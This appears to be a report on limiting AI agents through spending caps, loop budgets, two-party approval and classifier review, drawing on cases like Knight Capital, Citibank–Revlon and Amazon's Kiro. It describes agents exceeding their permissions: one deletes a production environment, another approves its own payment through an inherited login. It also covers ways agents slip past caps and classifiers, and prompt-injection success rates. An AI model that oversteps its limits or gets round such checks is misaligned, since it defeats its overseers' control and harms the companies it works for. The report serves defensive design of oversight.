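The revised version adds up what each customer has received over a rolling window and calculates the reserve from the total *E* as 1.5 × (*E* − 50), or zero if *E* is below $50. Ten coupons now need 675 units, the same as the refund. The formula alone would still release the first seven coupons, which together need only 450 units, so the revised version also calculates the reserve for the whole bundle before releasing the first coupon. It's hard to see how it could do this when an agent sends its requests one at a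 time over an afternoon. Chen's test used a fixed horizon, and in real use some of the coupons might still get through.

An agent could also reduce the charge for an action by using a different tool. Dropping a table required a reserve of 1,000 units, but when the same command arrived as raw database code, the software classified it as a generic external action, charged 230 units and ran it. Chen fixed this by translating such commands into their standard form before calculating the charge.

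### Limits on what the agent costs to run

An agent also costs money while it works, and it may keep trying after repeated failures. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system in which an operator can read the limits on a job before starting it. Each step has an agent that does the work, a separate check that decides whether the work is acceptable, and a budget. The budget limits attempts, elapsed time and, optionally, tokens, the units of text that AI companies usually charge for. A run also stops early after a set number of consecutive attempts that change nothing.

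A late step that fails may send the work back to an earlier step, which then gets a fresh set of attempts. The most attempts that a whole job can make is

(*R* + 1) × Σ *m*ᵥ,

where *m*ᵥ is the maximum number of attempts at step *v* and *R* is the number of times the job may send work back. If a payables job had three steps with limits of 10, 5 and 5, and *R* were 2, the agent could make at most 60 attempts. *R* has to be one limit for the whole job. If each step had its own, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever while both counters still showed credit.

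The count also has to survive a restart. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software reads it from a permanent log. When the researchers removed this safeguard as a test, the run never ended. A daily payment total that the checkpoint kept only in memory would have the same weakness.

A limit of 60 attempts doesn't cap the bill unless the operator also limits what the attempts cost, for example with the optional cap on tokens.

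The researchers found a serious defect in their own time limit. All 69 loops in their catalogue had one, and the software displayed it before each run but checked it only between attempts. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

Enforcing the time limit exposed another mistake, which was that the limit was too short for real agents. Of the 69 loops, 65 allowed 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The demonstration program used for testing needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so it never came near the limit. Over 31 measured turns, real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds, and the slowest turn took 270.6 seconds. The researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds per permitted attempt, based on the 75th percentile of the measured turns, plus time for a handover note. If they had used the slowest turn instead,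 the time limit would never have taken effect before the limit on attempts.

Even with the fix, a job can run longer than its declared time limit. The software stops the agent on schedule but lets the separate check finish, and in the released version that check may take as long as the limit itself. A job with a 15-minute limit could therefore last 30 minutes.

Bhardwaj and colleagues propose finding such defects by deleting the code that enforces a limit and checking whether any test fails. If none does, the limit is only a label. The payables company could run a similar check by trying to pay $5,001 in a test system.

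### Knight Capital and the limit that nothing enforced

In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while one of its accounts had a $2 million limit. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and US regulation already required automatic caps on such trading.

The requirement came from Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. A broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would take a customer's total, or the whole firm's, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also block orders that exceed price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

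The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes what happened. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to market, but a technician missed one of the eight. On 1 August, a setting meant for the new software made that server run old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code had counted the shares already traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. Knight had moved this counter in 2005 without retesting the code, so the server kept sending orders after a customer's order was complete.

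The server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

One of Knight's limits kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the market price, but it didn't restrict quantity or apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The account where the unexplained positions piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that account to any automatic control, so the server kept sending orders.

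Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen soon after the market opened. The screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Even with a better screen, people could hardly have reacted in time. The positions added up to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, and at an even pace they would have passed $2 million in about a second. The technology team then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old code there too.

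In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as the first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC criticized Knight for lacking adequate checks just before orders left for the market, where the fault was, though it had checks earlier in the process. A cap at the last point before an action takes effect works the same way for an AI agent as for the ordinary software on Knight's server, even though an agent can fail in many more ways. It also doesn't depend on anyone having predicted the fault.

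### Spending limits in agent payment products

Stripe, a payments company, offers a wallet called Link that people can connect to an AI agent. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent creates a spend request for a specific amount at a specific seller. Once the customer approves it, Link returns a single-use payment credential, and the agent never sees the customer's real card or bank number. This combines a per-action cap with a limit on who can be paid. If an injected instruction sent the agent to a different shop, a credential restricted to the original seller shouldn't work there, and the seller couldn't use it for a second charge.

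The product relies more on the customer to limit the running total. An agent can create many spend requests, but each needs its own approval, so the total depends largely on how many the customer approves. Link also sets a maximum, which may vary with the customer's buying behaviour and the agent they use. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Stripe said it planned to let people set their own spending limits and choose when an agent may act without further approval. Caps would then have to limit spending that the customer's approvals limit now. It would matter much more whether a monthly limit covers a rolling period or resets each month, and whether two agents can spend the same balance at once.

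Other companies are building payment cards for agents, ranging from single-transaction cards to cards with a recurring budget, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026). A single-transaction card limits the loss to one purchase, but someone or something has to issue a new card for every purchase. A recurring budget is more convenient for subscriptions or advertising, but if the agent goes wrong, the company can lose the full budget in every period until someone cancels the card.

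### Purchases that fit the limit but shouldn't happen

The main objection to caps is that an agent can stay within its limit and still buy something it has no authority to buy. In an example from PYMNTS, a company has approved a renewal with a named supplier, but its agent accepts a cheaper quote from another seller. The company spends less than planned, but on a purchase nobody approved.

The objection is right, and it applies to many of the payables agent's likely mistakes. The agent can pay the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers, or pay in full for goods that the warehouse has sent back, while staying well under $5,000. A narrower cap would help with some of these. For instance, a card restricted to the approved supplier would have blocked the cheaper quote. But if the supplier and the amount are both right, a cap on payments can't distinguish a real invoice from a duplicate.

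Defenders of caps can reply that a cap is meant to limit the size of a loss, and that other controls should judge the purpose of a purchase. This reply is good but incomplete. A cap applies even to mistakes the company didn't anticipate, so the same $5,000 limit covers a misread decimal point, a forged invoice and a hijacked agent. It also applies when a reviewer has missed the problem.

However, the reply holds only if the harm is roughly proportional to the number that the cap limits. The email with the full ledger attached costs nothing to send, and a payment of $200 might renew a contract that binds the company for three years. Chen treats actions that bind an outside party as a separate class, arguing that no budget can measure what it would take to undo someone else's obligation. Even so, the software carries out such an action if its reserve fits the remaining budget, and refers it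 to a person only if it doesn't. When Chen replayed recorded airline-booking sessions, these actions began to fit at a budget somewhere between 500 and 750 units. The company could limit the agent to one contract renewal a week, but that renewal might still be a bad one, and a person or a separate program would have to read it to find out.

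## Requiring a second party to approve

Under dual control, a second party has to approve the contract renewal before it takes effect. This approver can consider things that a cap doesn't cover, such as how long the contract lasts or whether the goods arrived. But the approver only helps by catching the first party's mistakes, and studies of both people and language models show that two reviewers often make the same ones.

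### From proposal to approval

Suppose the payables agent proposes paying a $12,000 invoice for a machine part, which is above the $5,000 threshold (the figures are still invented). The checkpoint freezes the request and sends it to a manager authorized to approve it.

If the manager's screen shows only the agent's summary, such as "matches purchase order, goods received", the manager is judging the agent's description rather than the payment itself. The checkpoint should show the frozen request, with the supplier, amount and account number that the connector will use. Beside it, the checkpoint should show the original invoice, the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record, which it fetches without going through the agent. The manager then approves or refuses under their own login. The payment goes out only if the manager approved it and the request has not changed since.

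Nobody may approve their own request. With two employees, the checkpoint can enforce this by comparing their names, but with an agent that isn't enough. If a clerk tells the agent to pay a friend's company and then approves the payment, the log shows that the agent proposed it and the clerk approved it, although the clerk was behind both. The checkpoint therefore has to record whose instructions the agent was following and bar both that person and the agent from approving the request. It also helps to separate other roles, because a manager who can both change a supplier's bank details and approve payments to that supplier could steal from the company alone.

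### Missile crews and bank clerks

The US Air Force uses a two-person rule to stop anyone from launching a nuclear weapon alone, by accident or on purpose. In a Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare the code in a launch order with a code from a safe that has two locks, and each officer can open only one. They then turn two keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A crew in another launch centre has to do the same. The officers check that the order is genuine, but they don't judge whether the launch is a good idea.

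Banks use maker-checker for much more ordinary transactions. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, confirms it. The checker has to think about the payment to catch an honest mistake, though even a checker who doesn't may deter a thief. The second missile officer has an easier job in this respect, because a second key stops a lone saboteur even if the officer holding it never thinks about the order.

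When an agent takes over the maker's job from a clerk, the company still has a proposer and an approver, but the manager is now the only person who judges each payment. The clerk used to look it over before the manager saw it.

### How much a second reviewer adds

A reviewer's miss rate, *m*, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad payments, and a payment goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, the pair lets through *m*² = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Out of 50 bad payments, one reviewer would let through 10 and the pair would let through 2.

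Misses are rarely independent, because some bad payments are hard for anybody to spot. Let *r* be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same payments. If *P* is the probability that both miss, the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events with the same rate is *r* = (*P* − *m*²) / (*m*(1 − *m*)). Rearranging gives

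*P* = *m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*).

At *r* = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, so the pair lets through 6 of the 50 bad payments. At *r* = 1, it lets through 10, as many as one reviewer would alone.

Dividing *P* by *m* gives the chance that the second reviewer misses a payment that the first has missed, which is *m* + *r*(1 − *m*). If each reviewer has a 20% miss rate, that chance is 20% when they are independent and 60% when *r* = 0.5. The second reviewer's overall miss rate is 20% in both cases, but only the payments that the first reviewer missed matter here.

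Reducing the correlation between reviewers' misses can help more than hiring better reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a miss rate of *m* = 20% and the correlation is *r* = 0.5. Halving both miss rates would cut the joint miss rate from 12% to 5.5%, while keeping them at 20% and making the misses independent would cut it to 4%.

A common reason two reviewers make the same mistake is that they both read the same summary. If it wrongly lists the goods as received, neither reviewer can catch the error without checking another source. Reviewers also defer to each other. An approver who sees that the finance director has already signed may look less closely, so the checkpoint should hide the first decision until the second approver has decided. Two AI reviewers built on the same model are likely to have the same weaknesses, so an instruction hidden in an invoice that fools one will probably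 fool the other.

### When the reviewers are language models

A company that uses a model to check its agent may choose one from a different developer, hoping that the two will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much models' mistakes differ. Nine models from seven families classified short texts, for instance deciding whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators.

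Across three data sets of 1,000 items each, the average correlation between two models' errors was between 0.33 and 0.39. This correlation is the *r* in the formula, so two reviewers that each miss 20% would both miss 9% to 10%, more than twice the 4% expected if their errors were independent.

Adding more models didn't help much. On the main data set, all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On those 51, no model had the right answer on which to base a veto. When the models agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Most of the correlation remained after Kohli accounted for the difficulty of the items, measured by how much human annotators disagreed. The task was much simpler than judging an agent's action, where correlations could be higher or lower.

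Choosing a model from a different developer seems to help a bit. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online shopping, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. If two models each miss 20% of problems, both would miss the same problem 12.5% of the time at the within-family correlation and 9.4% at the cross-family one.

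The developer's name is an imperfect guide, however. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the *r* of the formula. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern continues, a company that replaces both of its models with more accurate ones may see their remaining errors overlap more.

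Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared mistakes than whether two models have the same developer. They compressed pairs of answers from 38 models and rated two models as more similar when their answers shared more compressible patterns. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 48% lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar, but still above zero. A company could run a similar comparison before picking a reviewer, but the link between similarity and shared mistakes was too weak to rely on for any single pair.

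The small test in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest of these to an approval system. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by an Anthropic model. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by an OpenAI model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the OpenAI model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from a third developer scored no higher than the Anthropic model did when reviewing its own work. This is weak evidence because Song is the only author, the paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and Song couldn't verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

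Independence is also of limited use if both reviewers are bad at reviewing. None of the ten models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) could distinguish wrong code from correct code well enough to serve as the check.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have had people check each other's work for decades, usually by having two nurses verify a dose before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, found too little evidence to say whether two checks are better than one. Of the 13 studies it included, three were of good quality, and only one of those showed a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

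One possible reason is that the second check is often not independent. In a large observational study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers at a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses nearly always did one. But the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1%). In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose, before the second nurse had worked it out. Where policy required a double-check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This interval is consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

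The same study found fewer errors when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it (odds ratio 0.71). Perhaps they paid more attention because they had a reason to be worried. Nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful anyway, and an observational study can't easily separate these explanations.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which a second check loses its value. Junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, and the check can become automatic. Time pressure and interruptions make these problems worse. Two people can also miss an error in the step they are checking. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been caught when the nurses double-checked, but all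 of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error.

Simulations with planted errors give a better idea of what a second check can do. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. In a more recent randomised trial of 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, nurses who checked alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 77.7%. The miss rate fell from 33.7% to 22.3%. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, it would have fallen to about 11%. Solving the formula for *r* gives roughly 0.49, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

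Part of that shortfall is probably lost effort, which the formula can't distinguish from shared blind spots. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026), the trial's lead researcher says that individual nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs than when checking alone. She attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard at a shared task. Only nurses with at least five years' experience benefited from the independent second check, and most of the nurses said such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

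Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks for everything. She cites *Evaluating Independent Double Checks in the Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* (2024), a study of a children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no rise in errors, deaths or length of stay. The study covered 37,968 doses given to 4,417 patients over 40 months. It wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes on the unit could have hidden some harm. Still, the result fits the finding that most required checks weren't independent, since dropping a check that wasn't working makes little difference.

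A payments company can avoid some of the nurses' problems because software can hide the first reviewer's answer from the second, while a nurse at the next bench can't help hearing it. But software can't make the second reviewer care, which is a reason for the payables company to ask for a second approval on only a few payments a day instead of all 200.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

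On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics maker Revlon. It instead sent them about $894 million, most of it the bank's own money, and in effect paid off the whole loan three years early.

Three people had handled the payment, under a procedure the bank called "six-eye" approval. Judge Jesse Furman explained in his post-trial decision of February 2021 how they all missed the error. To make the interest payment in the bank's loan software, the staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, and tried to divert the principal to an internal account. They needed to enter that account in three separate fields, but the maker filled in only one. The checker and the final approver both believed that one was enough, so the entry looked correct to them.

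For this mistake, the correlation between the reviewers was close to 1. Each of them looked at the payment, but they approved it because they shared a false belief about how the software worked, and a fourth approver with the same belief would have approved it too. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. If the final approver had seen "$894 million will leave the bank", he would probably have stopped the payment even without understanding the three fields.

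Citibank staff noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Judge Furman ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned his ruling in September 2022, so Citibank could recover the money, but only after two years of litigation.

The payables company could have the same problem if every approver learned the agent's interface from the same short guide. It would help if the approval screen showed the effect of an action in plain terms, including the total amount, the recipient and the account the money leaves, so approvers could recognise a wrong result without knowing its cause.

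### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involved a change that apparently had no second approver, though the Financial Times and Amazon disagree about much of what happened. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's February 2026 report. Four people familiar with the matter said that AWS engineers had let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. In both cases, according to the newspaper, the tools had the same permissions as the engineers who ran them, and the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require.

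Amazon replied that the event was extremely limited. It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave someone too much access, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident didn't involve a customer-facing AWS service, so part of the dispute may be over what counts as an AWS outage.

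Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment (the live system rather than a test copy), according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The newspaper relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon's later review was internal. Outsiders can't tell from this evidence how far Kiro's judgement was to blame.

The accounts agree that access was broader than it should have been, and Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon makes a fair point that an engineer could have caused the same outage by hand, but that is also a good reason to require a second approval no matter who or what makes the change. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare company Veradigm, likewise told TechTarget that neither people nor AI tools should have such access without peer review.

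It is harder to say whether a reviewer would have prevented this outage. The reviewer might have mistaken a request to "recreate the environment" for routine maintenance and approved it. A request that also listed the services that would go offline would have given the reviewer a better chance of preventing the outage.

### When the agent and its operator are the same party

An agent that inherits its operator's permissions can defeat dual control without anyone intending it. Suppose a finance manager starts a payables agent from her own account, which can approve payments above $5,000. The agent proposes a $12,000 payment and gets a message that the payment needs approval. It looks for a way to finish the task, finds that it can call the approval tool, and approves the payment. The checkpoint has received a valid proposal and a valid approval from an authorised manager, but the manager hasn't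 seen either.

If the request and the approval both appear under the manager's name, the rule against approving one's own request should block the payment. But many companies give agents a separate account for some tasks and let them use a person's login for others. If the agent requested the payment from its own account and approved it from the manager's, the names would differ and the payment would go through.

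To prevent this, the company can give the agent its own identity, with permission to propose payments but not to approve them. The manager should then approve payments in an application the agent can't open, preferably on a different device.

According to AWS, Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action, which gives the engineer a chance to stop the agent's mistakes. But if the engineer who started the agent also approves its actions, nobody checks the engineer. An engineer who has misunderstood the system, as Citibank's staff had, would give the agent a bad instruction and then approve the result. This kind of confirmation is enough for an organisation that only wants protection from the agent's errors, but guarding against the engineer's errors as well requires a second person.

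The same collapse can happen when one agent approves another's actions. If both run under the same account, or the first agent can edit the instructions the second follows, an attacker who takes over the first may control both.

### The EU's rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a two-person check, but only for remote biometric identification systems. These identify people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act or make a decision based on an identification unless at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither the system that made the match nor a second AI system would count as one of the two people.

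The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This could exempt some of the uses in which a false match does the most damage, such as an arrest.

The word "separately" suggests independence, but the article doesn't require the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer. The Act's introductory recitals add that the two people may include the system's operator, and that automatically recording their separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second really looked. The observers in the children's hospital found that required checks can be done almost every time but almost never independently.

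The requirement was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new date for the category that includes remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027. Article 14(5) doesn't cover an agent that pays invoices or manages servers, so a company that wants two people to approve such an agent's actions has to write that rule itself.

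## How well people and classifiers catch dangerous actions

A company that wants a second party to approve its agent's actions must choose between a person and a classifier, a language model that reads each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic has compared the two on its own coding agent, Claude Code. Users previously approved most commands themselves, but in the newer auto mode a classifier decides for them. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in the result.

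### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic described the experiment in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.)

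The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and missed 86.4%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%) and missed 11.0%.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A decline in reviewers' attention as approval requests repeat is usually called approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been less careful from the start.

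Fatigue also can't be the main reason for the low score, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

### What a person adds to the classifier

A person working alongside the classifier could catch what it misses. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction.

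| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection only from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

The person adds little to the classifier mainly because people caught so few dangerous commands of any kind, not because the two share blind spots. The correlation between their misses, which matters so much for a pair of similar reviewers, is only about 0.09 here. Even with no correlation, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses, and detection would have reached 90.5%. A reviewer who caught three quarters of those misses would have raised detection to about 97%.

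The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way behind a classifier as they did alone. They might check even less carefully because they trust the classifier, or more carefully because they see fewer prompts. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

### How far the result carries

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they lost nothing if they approved a command that wiped a database. A developer with a year of work in that database might have read the prompt more carefully. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

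All the work was coding, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. That probably made the classifier's job easier, because it is worse at judging actions whose danger depends on what the user meant. A manager checking a $12,000 invoice is also doing a different job from a tester glancing at a line of code, so neither miss rate is much help in predicting how often the payables company's manager would miss a bad invoice.

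Anthropic also doesn't report a false alarm rate in its account of the experiment. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% is only impressive if the classifier also lets ordinary commands through. Anthropic had measured false alarms separately in March.

These limits could change both figures a good deal, but they are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. For routine prompts in coding work, the classifier very likely catches more dangerous actions than the people do.

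### What happens in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for this, though it may be true, because most prompts concern harmless commands. OpenAI reports that its automated reviewer, which doesn't get fatigued, approves around 99% of the requests it sees.

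More tellingly, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently do push back when they see a whole proposal. But a user might reject a plan because it is clumsy or not what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

Many users have stopped reviewing actions altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. This strengthens Anthropic's case for the classifier, because these users would otherwise have no review at all.

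Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested turned up in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database.

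These percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode has 10 sessions with serious harm, and that the safety system flags all of them among 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, those sessions are longer. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work. The figures fit the claim that auto mode is safer, but they would be poor evidence for it without the experiment.

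### How Anthropic's classifier decides

Anthropic explained the design in March 2026. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision. Suppose the payables agent writes "the manager has already approved this supplier" next to a payment. A classifier given that note might allow the payment because of it, even if the agent was mistaken or an attacker had planted the claim. Removing the tool results also keeps most prompt injections away from the classifier.

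In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

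The classifier works in two stages. First, a quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real cases of an overeager agent.

| | False alarms | Misses on 52 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
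| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first has flagged. It can release those actions but can't catch any that the first stage let through, so false alarms fall and misses rise. Nobody has tested this classifier on supplier payments, but if the same rates applied to the payables agent's 200 daily payments, the first stage alone would hold up 17 good payments a day, and both stages together would hold up about one.

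A miss rate of 17% on 52 cases means about nine misses, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The same error could occur if a manager told the payables agent to "sort out the overdue invoices" and it paid a disputed one.

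When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is there. This fallback matters because an agent can keep trying. If each attempt at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because repeated attempts at the same thing are unlikely to be independent. Even so, a miss rate for single actions understates the risk from an agent that persists.

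In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't show whether this advice is right, because few of the testers seem to have been reviewing carefully and nobody measured how much a careful reviewer catches.

Auto mode has become the normal way to use Claude Code. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

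### Automatic review in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI has made a similar change in Codex, its coding agent. Users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access with little oversight, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Under Auto-review, Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and connections it can reach. When Codex requests to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request in place of the user. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

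Both companies let routine work through unreviewed, but they define routine differently. Anthropic sends shell commands to its classifier unless a narrow rule already allows them, whereas Codex can run a command without review if it stays inside the sandbox. The Codex design therefore depends heavily on what its owner has put in the sandbox. If the only copy of a ledger is in there, the agent can delete it without review.

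OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the reviewer sees only requests to cross the boundary. It also warns that the reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual situations, and that Auto-review isn't a deterministic security guarantee. The same warning would apply to Anthropic's classifier.

Outside testers have attacked both products in work that Anthropic commissioned or took part in, and published. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, so neither rate applies to ordinary traffic.

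Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. OpenAI's Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a reduction of more than two thirds. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with auto mode off. Anthropic's classifier therefore had almost nothing left to catch, and the gap between the two companies' results reflects the models more than the reviewers. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review, which may perform differently.

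### Do reviewers become less careful with practice?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment worked for one session each. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a slower change over seven months. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents in public software projects.

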